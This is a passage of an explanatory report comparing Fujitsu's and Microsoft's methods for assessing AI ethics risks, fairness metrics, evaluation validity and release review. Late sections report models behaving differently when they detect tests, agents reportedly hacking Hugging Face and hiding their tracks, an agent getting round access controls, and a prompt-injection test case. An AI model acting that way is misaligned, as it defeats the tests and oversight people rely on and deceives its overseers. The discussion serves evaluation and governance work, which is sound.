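Finally, the analyst sorts the risks into *events*, which affect stakeholders, and *factors*, which cause the events. An event can also be a factor in another event. In Fujitsu's case on predicting reoffending, biased historical data is a factor in unfair risk scores, and those scores are a factor in media reports that the system is racist.

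### Fujitsu's loan-screening case

Nitta and colleagues give the example of a loan system that learns from how well past borrowers repaid. It uses an applicant's details, transaction history and credit score to recommend approval or refusal, and a loan officer makes the final decision.

In Fujitsu's diagram, interaction 105 is the arrow from the AI model to the inference result. The analyst looks up that type of interaction and finds "group fairness", which is described as keeping differences between groups within a tolerated range. The analyst then writes the opposite as the risk, which in this case is that the result is unfair according to gender or race. The number 105 is only a label for that arrow, and another diagram of the same system may number it differently.

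Fujitsu's *AI Ethics Impact Assessment Casebook* (2022) works through a similar system in two versions. In one, the AI's decision goes straight to the applicant. In the other, a loan officer receives it and decides. The table combines Fujitsu's results for both:

| Risk | Characteristic | AI replies directly | Officer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Event:* women and dark-skinned people find it hard to get a loan | Maintenance of social trust | Yes | Yes |
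| *Factor:* the model is less likely to approve them | Group fairness | Yes | Yes |
| *Factor:* developers tuned the model for accuracy without considering fairness | Sufficiency of test scenarios | Yes | Yes |
| *Factor:* the model directly uses credit scores that favoured men and light-skinned people | Sufficiency of data attributes | Yes | Yes |
| *Factor:* past loan decisions may have been unfair | Independence of training labels from protected attributes | Yes | Yes |
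| *Event:* people whom the system refuses cannot appeal | Controllability of results | Yes | No |
| *Factor:* designers planned no appeal process | Controllability of results | Yes | No |
| *Factor:* officers follow the AI without considering whether it is reasonable | Validity of evaluation | No | Yes |

The comparison shows that the method is good at identifying risks that depend on how a model is used. Two banks could buy the same model and face different risks because only one of them put a person between the model and the applicant. The table also separates causes that need different remedies. Retraining the model on better data might make its results fairer, but it wouldn't give applicants a way to appeal.

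Some of the results are less convincing. The lack of an appeal process is no longer listed as a risk once a loan officer is involved, although employing loan officers doesn't oblige a bank to hear appeals. An officer who simply follows the AI would be little help to an applicant challenging a refusal. Nitta and colleagues' simpler diagram does include an arrow for an applicant's objection to the officer, so the analyst, not the method, is probably responsible for the omission.

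Fujitsu drew the applicant's family in both diagrams but listed no harm to them. Recent immigrants don't appear, because the protected attributes in the case are gender, age and race.

### What the validation shows

Fujitsu's *AI Ethics Impact Assessment* (2022), the white paper on the method, reports a test on about 15 incidents chosen from more than 150 in the AI Incident Database to cover different industries and types of AI. The team describes these incidents as previously unseen. It found that it could map the risks behind every incident to interactions and extract all of those risks with the method. Fujitsu wrote in its press release that it had identified the issues "in advance".

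The team was reconstructing systems whose failures were already public, which made the risks easier to identify. In the casebook's recruitment case, for example, one risk is that the word "woman" in a résumé lowers an applicant's score. The characteristic behind it is "appropriateness of machine learning/statistical analyses", which a developer could violate in many ways. Someone who knew about the real incident could easily choose the right one, but an analyst looking at the system before launch would have had only the general phrase to work from.

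Knowing the outcome also makes the diagram easier to draw. The team's diagram of the reoffending system includes the media as an observer and lists the risk that they report racist results from the system, as had already happened with a similar system in the United States.

The test also counted only the incidents the method recovered, not its false alarms. An analyst who listed every imaginable risk for every system would have recovered all 15 incidents too, but the list would have been useless. Counting false alarms would help show whether the method lets a team concentrate on the risks that matter. False alarms are hard to count, because a risk that never materialised might have been unrealistic or a real danger that somebody prevented. A better test would give analysts the pre-launch documents of systems that later failed and of similar systems that didn't, without telling them which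 were which.

The lists may be long. Fujitsu's *Promoting Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes a trial in which an automated version listed 150 potentially unethical events for a single job-matching website in Iwate, a prefecture in northern Japan. Fujitsu concluded that the list justified the measures the local employment centre had discussed, but did not report how many of the events anyone considered likely.

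### What eight participants thought

Nitta and colleagues tested the assumption about interactions separately, with a questionnaire. The eight participants all had experience of AI ethics case studies, and three were researchers in AI fairness. They had a week to look at nine cases from the incident database, including a chatbot, a factory robot and a police facial recognition system. The Fujitsu team had already carried out the assessments and drawn the diagrams.

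For each risk, participants said whether the team had linked it to the right interaction. They could call the link valid, call it valid but add that other interactions mattered too, reject it in favour of other interactions, or say that no interaction was relevant. The researchers then calculated a score for each answer in each case:

*score = number of times participants gave the answer ÷ (number of risks in the case × number of participants)*

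Eight people judging each risk in a three-risk case would produce 24 judgements. The combined score for the two "valid" answers exceeded 0.7, which would mean at least 17 of those 24.

This is evidence that people who know the field find the links plausible. But the participants were judging risks that someone else had already found and placed, which is much easier than finding them. The score also counts "valid but there are other relevant interactions" as agreement, even though that answer means the diagram was incomplete. For example, the team linked the problem with the word "woman" to the step in which the model learns from data. One participant pointed out that it also belonged to the step in which the hiring company supplies the data. The step a problem is linked to determines whether the developer or the customer should fix it.

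Two of the nine cases, on recruitment and reoffending, also resemble the cases from which the team derived its assumption, so agreement on those two is weak evidence that the assumption holds elsewhere.

In a second task, the researchers left one risk blank in each case and asked participants to fill it in from the guideline's text. They measured whether participants found this easy, not whether they answered correctly. More than 80% said it was easy for five cases, including the chatbot and the recruitment system, where the risk was discrimination. Fewer said so for the factory robot, a teacher evaluation system and video interviews. The third step may therefore be hardest for systems with less familiar problems, where teams would most need help.

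Nitta and colleagues acknowledge that eight participants were too few, that the group leaned towards researchers who already knew AI ethics, and that the setting of the questions was a problem. Fujitsu designed the method for people who don't know AI ethics, but the study didn't test it on them.

### A comparison with experts' own list

Fujitsu's method came closest to an outside test in 2022, when the company worked with researchers from the University of Tokyo and the consultancy Deloitte. The Tokyo researchers had their own framework, the Risk Chain Model, in which people with a stake in an AI service discuss what could stop it from achieving its purpose. They had already used it to produce 16 risk scenarios for a recruitment system. The joint team then applied Fujitsu's method to the same system and identified seven of the 16 scenarios, according to the university's institute.

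The team found that three kinds of risk were hard to identify automatically: changes in the business environment or among users, misuse such as using the predictions for another purpose, and damage to the company's reputation.

The results of 7 out of 16 and 15 out of 15 aren't directly comparable, because the Tokyo group set out to cover business and social risks of every kind, including some that an ethics guideline barely addresses. Missing misuse risks is harder to excuse, since Fujitsu's model includes a characteristic on considering misuse, and its chatbot case applies it to people who deliberately teach the chatbot to be abusive. The lookup probably missed these risks because it works on the arrows in a diagram, and a diagram normally shows how people are supposed to use a system.

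The experts had discussed the recruitment system more than ten times, but the risk factors from Fujitsu's model led them to two new safeguards against unfairness. One was to check that the labels in the training data were valid, and the other was to have a third party monitor the system regularly. Hideaki Shiroyama, who directed the Tokyo institute, concluded that asking stakeholders to talk about risks is necessary but not sufficient. He also suspected that the results of Fujitsu's method would depend on the assessor's skill.

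This joint project covered a single system and was not an independent evaluation. No outside group appears to have published its own test of the method since.

### An outside yardstick

The published model measures a system against the European guidelines, not against Fujitsu's own AI Commitment. The company's five pledges came from a different source. Fujitsu's Japanese slides on the Commitment (2019) trace them to five principles from AI4People, which are the four principles of medical ethics plus explainability. The pledges and the guidelines still overlap a good deal:

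| Fujitsu's pledge | Nearest European requirements |
|---|---|
| Provide value to customers and society | Societal and environmental well-being, in part |
| Human Centric AI, including fairness and safety | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; technical robustness and safety |
| A sustainable society | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Respect and support human decisions | Human agency and oversight; transparency |
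| Transparency and accountability | Transparency; accountability |
| None | Privacy and data governance |

The biggest difference is privacy, which the guidelines require and the pledges don't mention. A Fujitsu system could therefore do badly on privacy without breaking any specific pledge. The pledges also promise value to customers, which has no real equivalent in the guidelines, so a system could do well in the assessment without anyone having checked whether it benefits the customer.

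Using someone else's guidelines makes the assessment harder for Fujitsu to weaken. If the company relaxed its Commitment, the seven requirements would stay the same. Outsiders can also compare the model with the guidelines to check whether Fujitsu left out or softened anything. They can't do this with Microsoft's new Standard because its text isn't public.

Fujitsu still has plenty of discretion because it wrote the lower levels of the model, decided which interactions each characteristic applies to, and decides when to update them. The European guidelines are voluntary, so a poor result has no automatic consequence. The casebook also warns that the guidelines don't cover every ethical issue that arises in practice and can't establish whether a system is legal. JDLA treats them as a minimum and recommends discussing everything else with stakeholders.

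A general guideline also misses some risks in specialised fields. In *Application of the AI Ethical Impact Assessment to the Insurance Sector*, Takahashi, Ghiara and colleagues (2024) built a second model from the European insurance supervisor's guidelines because the original covered only general risks. At the time of the JDLA session, Fujitsu supported one model per guideline and had not worked out how to combine several. It could in principle build a model from its own Commitment, but the Commitment's five short pledges would provide little material for the model's lower levels.

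### What Fujitsu's method and Microsoft's form are likely to miss

A Fujitsu analyst starts with the structure of the system and looks up what could go wrong at each point. Teams filling in Microsoft's 2022 form start instead with the uses of a product and consider who could benefit or be harmed.

A Microsoft team is therefore more likely to miss a cause of harm deep inside the system. Microsoft's form has a section on data requirements, but it doesn't require the team to trace a harm back through the model, the training labels and the people who supplied them. Fujitsu's analyst has to consider each of those links, even if nobody had thought of a problem there.

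Fujitsu's analyst is more likely than a Microsoft team to miss harms that occur outside the diagram. For example, an immigrant whom the bank refuses might turn to an expensive lender. That lender has no connection to the bank's system, so the analyst would have little reason to draw it. A Microsoft team has a blank space for harms to applicants and could write this one there. Microsoft's questions about misuse could also lead the team to think of a lender that targets desperate people.

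Fujitsu's "group fairness", like Microsoft's F2, compares only the groups that someone has listed, so both could overlook recent immigrants. Fujitsu's analyst might still notice them, because the model also includes "conformance to the population", a check on whether training data reflect the people the system will be used to assess. Applying it to the bank's records could reveal how few past borrowers were immigrants.

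The screener's electricity use matches none of Microsoft's goals. The European requirements include environmental well-being, yet neither version of Fujitsu's loan case includes an environmental risk, so a broader guideline doesn't by itself ensure that an assessment will cover such risks.

Fujitsu's method also stops earlier than Microsoft's, ending with a list of risks and their causes. The casebook doesn't rank the risks by severity, and each organisation has to choose its own measures to address them. Fujitsu accepts no liability for what the method misses. Microsoft's form leads on to the requirements in its Standard, so a company could sensibly use Fujitsu's diagram to find risks and Microsoft's requirements to deal with them.

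### Automation, generative AI and commercial use

Fujitsu has since automated part of the third step. In April 2023 it announced software that suggests what a general check item means for a particular system. The software draws on thousands of passages from reports of past incidents, with each passage linked to one or more of 150 check items. For a loan screener, it might turn a question about the diversity of the people in the data into one about bias towards lending to men. It also traces how a problem could spread from the developer to the model and then to the loan officer's decision.

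Fujitsu reports that its own risk assessment team cut the work from several days to two hours. Companies are more likely to do a shorter assessment. But if two hours produced a list as long as the one for the Iwate website, the assessor would have 48 seconds for each event. Suggestions from past incidents could also steer people towards problems that journalists have already reported. In the loan example, assessors might find it harder to notice the recent immigrants if the software keeps suggesting gender.

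The automated version is sold through AKOS AI, a startup in Naples that makes software for managing AI risks. Fujitsu (2025) announced that it had supplied five tools for the startup's platform, AKOS HUB. The platform's AI Impact Assessment Package uses Fujitsu's method to map a system, identify interactions and generate a table of risks. A separate package, built on a different Fujitsu tool, covers compliance with the EU's AI Act. Customers answer a questionnaire, and the software works out the system's risk level and lists the actions they need to take. Keeping the packages separate makes sense because Fujitsu warns that the ethics guidelines do not test whether a system is legal.

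There is little public evidence about how customers use the method. OECD's *Fujitsu AI Ethics Impact Assessment*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, invites users to submit examples but shows none.

For generative AI, Fujitsu mainly offers other tools. In August 2026, Fujitsu still offered the original method on its research page, *Toward AI safety and its trustworthy materialization AI Ethics Research*, but listed a separate product for large language models, LLM Bias Diagnosis. It checks a model's answers for stereotypes and other biases. Fujitsu's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) also describes a scanner that checks language models for more than 7,700 known security vulnerabilities.

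An analyst could still draw a diagram for a single product built on a language model, such as a bank's customer service chatbot. A general-purpose model has too many possible users and settings for one diagram, a problem Microsoft's 2022 form also had with platforms. Agents could be even harder to diagram, because an agent that chooses its own tools and contacts other people or software creates new interactions as it works, and the analyst can't draw them all beforehand.

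## How is a system's behaviour tested against a written principle?

Microsoft's form and Fujitsu's diagram both produce predictions. To learn whether a loan screener actually treats people fairly, a team has to run it and measure what it does. The team can't measure fairness directly, so it has to choose an observable proxy.

### From a concept to a score

Social scientists have long had this problem with concepts such as democracy and intelligence. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and Pangakis, 2024) adapts their approach for AI. Microsoft Research's Sociotechnical Alignment Center uses the resulting framework, which has four levels. The examples in the table are invented.

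| Level | Loan screener | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| *Background concept:* the broad idea, with all its meanings | Fairness | Not demeaning people |
| *Systematised concept:* a precise definition | People who would repay have the same chance of approval, whatever their group | No answer presents a group as less worthy of respect, including as a joke |
| *Measurement instrument:* a procedure for observing it | Past applications with known outcomes, and a formula for comparing groups | 5,000 prompts, and instructions for the people who review the answers |
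| *Measurements:* results for single cases, which the team combines into a score | Wrongful refusals of 10% in one group and 40% in another | 40 demeaning answers, or 0.8% |

According to Wallach and colleagues, AI developers appear to skip the second level and go straight from the broad idea to an instrument. For example, a team that downloads a ready-made "toxicity" test for its chatbot also adopts the test's definition of toxicity, perhaps without reading it. A written definition gives more people a say. A loan applicant probably couldn't review the test software, but could easily object that the definition covers approvals but not interest rates.

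Each link in the chain can fail in its own way:

- **Concept to definition.** The definition leaves out something people care about, such as the interest rate.
- **Definition to instrument.** The procedure measures something else. The bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to, so a test on its records leaves out everyone it turned away.
- **Instrument to measurements.** People apply the procedure inconsistently. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a joke is demeaning.
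- **Measurements to score.** An average hides a problem. An error rate of 2% could mean 1% for most applicants and 21% for the 5% who are recent immigrants.

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the work, offers a set of "lenses" for checking whether measurements are valid, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to. Social scientists' standard checks include whether an instrument covers every part of the definition, whether two ways of measuring the same thing agree, and whether the scores predict later events. For the last of these, the loan team could look at whether the groups with the most wrongful refusals in testing also win the most appeals after launch.

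### A fairness test, and a system that passes it unfairly

The four-fifths rule, one of the best-known fairness tests, comes from US federal hiring guidelines issued in 1978. Under the rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. People have since applied the same calculation to other decisions, including loans.

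Suppose the bank's screener approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 42 of 100 in group B:

*42% ÷ 60% = 0.70*

That is below 0.8, so the screener fails. It would have to approve at least 48 people in group B to pass.

The ratio is a rough measure. With only ten applicants in each group, six approvals against four would give 0.67, but a difference of two people could easily be luck. The result also depends on which outcome the team counts. Approval rates of 98% and 90% give a high ratio of 0.92, even though the screener refuses people in the second group five times as often.

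The rule also doesn't measure whether the screener refused the right people. Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants in each group would repay, and a new version of the screener approves 60 people in group A and 50 in group B. The ratio is now 0.83, which passes, but the screener has refused at least 10 people in group B who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 54 | 36 |
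| Would repay, refused | 6 | 24 |
| Would not repay, approved | 6 | 14 |
| Would not repay, refused | 34 | 26 |
| **Approval rate** | 60% | 50% |
| **Wrongful refusals among those who would repay** | 10% | 40% |

The new version wrongly refuses people in group B four times as often. This could happen if group B were recent immigrants, because the screener would have little credit history to go on. It would refuse more people who would have repaid and approve more who would not. The mistaken approvals would raise group B's approval rate, making the wrongful refusals hard to see in a test that only compares approval rates.

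A system can also fail the four-fifths rule without making any mistakes. The perfect screener described earlier approved 80% of one group and 50% of the other, a ratio of 0.625, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

It would be nice to satisfy both tests, but the arithmetic gets in the way when groups repay at different rates. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of those people whom the screener approves, and *f* the share of the others whom it approves anyway. Then:

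*approval rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f*

If the screener is equally accurate for both groups, with the same *t* and *f*, the approval rates still differ by *(p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>B</sub>) × (t − f)*. With repayment rates of 80% and 50%, *t* at 90% and *f* at 20%, the screener approves 76% of group A and 55% of group B, a ratio of 0.72. The team could get above 0.8 by raising *f*, but this would mean making more bad loans in both groups. To close the gap completely, it would have to make *t* equal to *f*, and the screener would then approve good and bad borrowers at the same rate.

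So choosing a metric means choosing between values. Someone who thinks group B's lower repayment rate results from past discrimination will probably want to compare approval rates, while someone who thinks each creditworthy person deserves the same chance will want to compare wrongful refusals. They can't settle that disagreement by collecting more data. Under Microsoft's fairness goal for loans, described earlier, the team starts from approval rates and can then justify differences.

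A team can also settle on a measure without much thought because it is easy to calculate. A bank can work out approval rates from its own records in an afternoon, but it can't do the same for wrongful refusals, because those records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid. It could lend to a small random sample of applicants whom the screener would refuse and see whether they repay, but that costs money, and a team under pressure will be tempted to use approval rates instead.

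### Turning written rules into tests

Unlike a loan screener, which gives one of two answers, a generative system can produce endless text, images or actions, most of which have no single correct version to compare them with. Testers therefore have to write prompts and judge whether each response breaks a rule.

In June 2026, Microsoft released an open-source framework for this, ASSERT, which stands for Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing. It builds on the Center's measurement framework and works in four steps:

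1. Break a written requirement down into a taxonomy, a structured list of the behaviours it covers, which people can inspect.
2. Generate test cases for each part of the list.
3. Run them on the system.
4. Score each result against the statement that the test case came from.

Suppose a bank has a customer service AI agent with the rule "never change a repayment date without the customer's approval". The taxonomy might include a customer who only asks what a change would cost, one who agrees to a different date, and one who agrees and then has doubts. It might also include prompt injection, such as an uploaded document with hidden text claiming that the customer has already approved. ASSERT would generate conversations for each case, and the score would be the share of conversations in which the agent broke the rule.

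The team can rerun the same tests whenever it changes the agent, to check that an improvement in one place hasn't broken something elsewhere. Microsoft has also built ASSERT into its Foundry platform so that customers can keep testing after launch.

The taxonomy is the most valuable part because it fills in the level that developers tend to skip. A compliance officer who can't program could read it and notice that it omits relatives who call on a customer's behalf. If nobody notices, the gap carries into every later step. ASSERT could generate thousands of conversations without a single relative in them, and the omission wouldn't lower the score. Even a perfect score only means that the agent follows the rule as written. The people who wrote the rule still have to judge whether it captures the principle.

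Red teaming, or testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm, can find problems that nobody has listed. Microsoft's AI Red Team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, using people and automated tools. But the Center found significant validity gaps in the metrics that red teams commonly use, and warned that these gaps can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety.

Two teams can test the same system with the same attack and report very different success rates, a common metric. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time. A team that tries it once per prompt will report a success rate of about 2%, while a team that tries it 50 times per prompt, and counts the prompt as broken if any attempt works, will report about 64%, because *1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup> = 0.64*. If these figures came from two different systems, a reader might conclude that one was 32 times safer than the other.

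### AI judges

Reading thousands of responses takes people a long time, so developers often use an AI judge, a model that assesses another model's output. Microsoft reports that the Center found significant validity gaps in this method as well. Microsoft still uses AI judges in its own products, for example to scan the pictures its image models generate.

One difficulty is that serious failures are rare. Imagine a judge that catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. A team runs it on 10,000 answers, of which 50 are harmful:

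| | Harmful answers | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 199 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,751 |

The judge classifies about 98% of answers correctly, but more than four in five of its flags are false alarms. It flags 244 answers (2.4%) as harmful, although only 50 (0.5%) are. It also understates differences between systems. If another system produced 100 harmful answers, twice as many, the judge would flag 288, an increase of only 18%.

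A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

*true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)*

Here that gives *(0.0244 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.005*, or 0.5%, which is the true rate. The correction only works if the error rates stay the same, and they may well change when the team uses the judge on a new model or in another language. People have to label a fresh sample each time to find out.

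Reviewers won't always agree on the labels either. If six of ten reviewers call an answer demeaning and four don't, teams often record only the majority view. A judge that answers "not demeaning" is then marked wrong, even though four reviewers agree with it. If a test contains many items like this, the team could choose a judge that is good at guessing majorities over one that is better at spotting clear harm. Recording the disagreement and scoring the judge separately on the clear cases would help.

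### How Microsoft tested its image models

Microsoft's account of MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2 shows how these methods fit together. The company launched the first in autumn 2025 and the second in spring 2026. The developers focused on explicit violence, nudity and child safety, and tested MAI-Image-1 in five steps:

1. They ran the model without any safety filters. Hostile prompts produced a limited number of harmful images, especially "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.
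2. They switched on filters for both prompts and finished images.
3. They tried the filtered system on Microsoft's own collection of hostile prompts. A small subset of the results needed a closer look. Most were mild or ambiguous, and the team added more detectors to deal with them.
4. They tested the improved system on a public benchmarking platform. The new safeguards blocked additional images, and the cases that remained were highly ambiguous.
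5. They reviewed child safety separately and found that the model could add children whom nobody had asked for, for example in response to "people jumping on a trampoline". They made the filter more sensitive, knowing that it would also block some harmless pictures.

Running the model without filters first let the team see what the filters contributed. After adding detectors, the team tested with new prompts. A better result on the prompts that exposed the problem might only have shown that the team had fixed the problem for those prompts.

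MAI-Image-2 started with the same safeguards. For this model, people also reviewed more than 2,000 images from private benchmarking. They judged "a very small number" potentially harmful, and Microsoft describes those as ambiguous, such as an image of a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. The safety system blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children. In further tests the ambiguous images appeared only sporadically, so the team attributed them to random variation, rated the model's risk as low and kept the existing safeguards.

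This is more detail than companies often give, but it leaves out the failure rates, so an outsider can't tell how small "very small" is. It also leaves out the definition of harm that the reviewers used, which matters a lot because most of the doubtful images are ambiguous. A reviewer with a written rule could say whether the crying child counts as harmful, while a reviewer without one might be tempted to dismiss an awkward picture.

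The list of risks in focus does not include stereotyping, although the 2022 Standard had a fairness goal for systems that depict people. An image model could pass every step above and still draw nearly every doctor as a man. Microsoft has added benchmarks on the fair representation of people to its internal testing platform, but the case study gives no results from them for either model.

### What 2,000 images can show

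Suppose reviewers had looked at 2,000 images and found no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each image fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is *(1 − p)<sup>2000</sup>*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0015. So the reviewers could say, with the usual 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.15%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives roughly the same limit.

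A failure rate of 0.15% may be fine if the failures are clumsy pictures, but it would be terrible if they were abusive. At a million images a day, it would mean 1,500 failures. To show that failures happen less than once in a million images, the team would need to check about three million images and find no failures. People can't review that many. An AI judge could, but at the false alarm rate in the earlier example it would flag about 60,000 harmless pictures.

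The calculation illustrates only the best case for a sample this size. Microsoft's reviewers found a few doubtful images. If there had been four, and the team had counted them all as failures, the upper limit would rise to about 0.46%. Microsoft also doesn't describe the images as a random sample of what customers would ask for.

Another problem is that the images may not be independent. If the 2,000 images had come from 100 prompts, with 20 images for each, the team would have learned a good deal about those 100 prompts and much less about all the others. People who want abusive images also keep trying prompts until one works, then share it, so the average failure rate matters less to them than whether any reliable attack exists. Red teaming is used to look for such attacks.

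There is good reason to have safeguards in several layers. If two filters each miss one harmful image in 100, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only one in 10,000. But filters trained on similar examples will probably miss many of the same images, so a team has to test them together to find out how much the second one adds.

### When a model detects the test

A bigger sample doesn't help if the system behaves differently outside the test. Microsoft reports research that found that reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer) change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. The models were more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt presented the situation as hypothetical or free of consequences.

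Microsoft calls this the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where workers appeared to change how they worked because researchers were observing them. In this research, signs of a test could make the model behave worse, which is a little surprising, since an employee would behave better when the boss is watching.

A pre-release test can be wrong in either direction because a model may behave differently when prompts are obviously artificial. It may comply more often than it would with real users, which leads the team to overestimate the danger, or it may detect a safety test and refuse more often, which leads the team to underestimate it. Suppose a model complies with 4% of harmful requests in testing and 1% in real use. Running ten times as many tests would measure the 4% more precisely but would not bring the estimate closer to 1%. Attackers can also exploit a model that complies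 more often with artificial prompts by presenting a real request as a hypothetical one.

When a model can detect tests, the best response is probably to make them look more like ordinary use, with realistic documents, working tools and conversations that don't begin with an obvious trap. Teams can also run the same request with and without signs of a test and report the difference. After release, they can compare test scores with monitoring results. A good score before release is weaker evidence for such a model than for the loan screener, which can't tell an old application from a new one.

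### Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct

Written rules for a model's behaviour can guide training as well as testing. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, opened a public consultation on a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct. The draft runs to 37 pages, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Its overriding objective is that humans must keep meaningful control over AI, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Under the draft, Microsoft's models must:

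- never resist correction or shutdown, or try to evade human oversight;
- communicate in ways that people can understand, without hiding their reasoning;
- treat any breach of the Code as a failure;
- refuse to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- not carry out offensive cyber operations;
- not generate violent or sexually explicit content.

The Code bars hiding reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). It also sets out a chain of command (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*), presumably to settle whose instructions come first when they conflict.

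Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the Code a constitution of sorts for future models in an interview reported in BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). He said the safety discussion was urgent after roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face in July and at times tried to cover their tracks. The draft states that Microsoft's AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might be entitled to rights, whereas Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models expresses deep uncertainty about whether Claude could have moral status.

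Microsoft was not yet training models on the Code when it published the draft. It planned to take comments for six weeks, publish a revised version in late 2026, and use that version to guide model development from 2027. The tests of MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2 therefore took place before the Code was due to guide model development.

The rule that any breach counts as a failure could have the most practical effect on training and testing. Developers often score an agent on whether it finishes a task. If an agent finished 95 out of 100 tasks but got round an access control in ten of those 95, it would score 95 for completion and 85 if the ten counted as failures. If developers also used the lower score in training, the agent would no longer earn a reward for getting round access controls.

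Some rules are easy to turn into tests. To check the rule on shutdown, a team could give an agent a long task in a simulated office, tell it to stop halfway, and see whether it does. Other rules need a definition first. A ban on violent content may or may not cover a battle scene in a history lesson. Microsoft asked the public how its AI should interact with someone in a sensitive state, and until the company settles on an answer, testers have no precise standard to measure against.

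If Microsoft trains a model on the Code and then writes its tests from the same text, a high score might only show that the model has learned to handle the situations the text describes. The team would need to reserve some unfamiliar situations for testing. A simulated shutdown may also be easy for the model to recognise as a test. If the model's reasoning is readable, testers could look in it for signs that the model had realised it was being tested.

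The Code doesn't appear to replace the six principles, which date from 2018 according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). The company's 2026 report still calls them its "north star". The principles guide the people who build and release AI, while the Code describes how a model should behave. The Code's rules on shutdown and oversight are closest to the principle of accountability, under which humans keep control of AI systems. Its rules on clear communication and visible reasoning support transparency, and its bans on weapons and cyberattacks support reliability and safety.

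Fairness depends much more on the particular product. A model could obey every instruction, explain itself clearly and shut down on request, and still refuse loans to immigrants who would have repaid them. The Code also covers only Microsoft's in-house models, and many Microsoft applications use other companies' models too, so a team would still have to test the finished product.

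## Who reviews the assessment, and can they stop a release?

A company's own employees review almost all of these assessments, and they sometimes stop a product. Fujitsu says it rejects projects whose risks it can't reduce, and committees at Google and IBM have turned down paying customers. It is hard to tell how often this happens because companies rarely publish their reviewers' decisions.

### A product's route through Microsoft

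Suppose a Microsoft team wants to release the loan screener. The team answers a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to estimate the risk and select the requirements. The screener affects access to credit, so it is a Sensitive Use and the case also goes to the Office of Responsible AI. A tool that tidies up meeting notes probably wouldn't go there.

Microsoft has used similar questions to check for legal problems. Before the EU's first bans on certain AI practices took effect in February 2025, Microsoft surveyed its engineering teams to find existing systems that the bans might cover, such as those used for social scoring. Experts read the replies and followed up with teams whose answers were unclear. Microsoft then kept the questions in the tool teams use to register new systems.

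In a Sensitive Use review, the Office advises the product team, or the team building a custom system for a customer, on how to handle the risks. In 2025 the Office started an Emerging Technologies programme to give teams early advice on technologies too new for any policy to cover, including agents that operate a computer.

The Responsible AI Council sits above the Office and meets every quarter. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead it. Its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business, and each is accountable for whether their group follows the rules. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders also report regularly to the board's Environmental, Social and Public Policy Committee.

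The Council and the board committee can supervise the programme, but they can't examine many products. At the current caseload, about 625 generative AI cases arrive between quarterly meetings. A few disputed releases could still reach the Council, though Microsoft's description of the process doesn't cover how that would happen or who would make the final decision.

### Ten cases a working day

From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft handled nearly 2,500 generative AI cases and more than 450 Sensitive Use cases. Assuming 250 working days in a year, that is about ten generative AI cases and nearly two Sensitive Use cases a day. Some cases may be counted in both figures, since a generative AI product can also be a Sensitive Use.

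Microsoft's Sensitive Use caseload is growing. The company has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. About 1,450 of them came before July 2025, an average of fewer than 250 a year, and the latest year's total was nearly double that average. More than 30% of the latest cases involved agents or similar systems that act with some autonomy.

Nearly 30% of the cases were custom systems for particular customers, and 10% of those, or about 13, were for financial services. A loan screener built for a bank would belong to this small group. Reviewers might see roughly one case from this group a month, which is enough to gain some experience but probably not enough to make the work routine.

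Microsoft's account of its release reviews gives neither the number of reviewers nor the time they spend on a case, so readers can't tell whether ten generative AI cases a day is a manageable load. Microsoft would need ten full-time reviewers if each case took a day, but one person could review a year's cases in about five months if each took 20 minutes.

Microsoft also says in one place that it conducted pre-release reviews of the 2,500 cases, and in another that teams submitted them to get guidance from experts. A team can ignore guidance more easily than a failed review, so the difference affects how much power the reviewers appear to have.

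### The missing number of refusals

Microsoft's account doesn't give the number of products that reviewers refused, and the company does not appear to have published it elsewhere. A few individual decisions are public. In April 2019, Joseph Menn of Reuters reported in *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* that the company had refused to supply facial recognition to a California police agency, which wanted it for officers' cars and body cameras. Smith said police would have stopped innocent women and people from minorities more often, because Microsoft had trained the system mostly on pictures of white men.

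Other reviews have ended in conditional approval. Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters described one in *Money, mimicry and mind control*, a 2021 article on ethics reviews at Microsoft, Google and IBM. Microsoft had software that could imitate a person's voice, which could help people with impaired speech but also produce political deepfakes. The company approved it on the condition that someone verified the speaker's consent and specially trained employees approved each sale.

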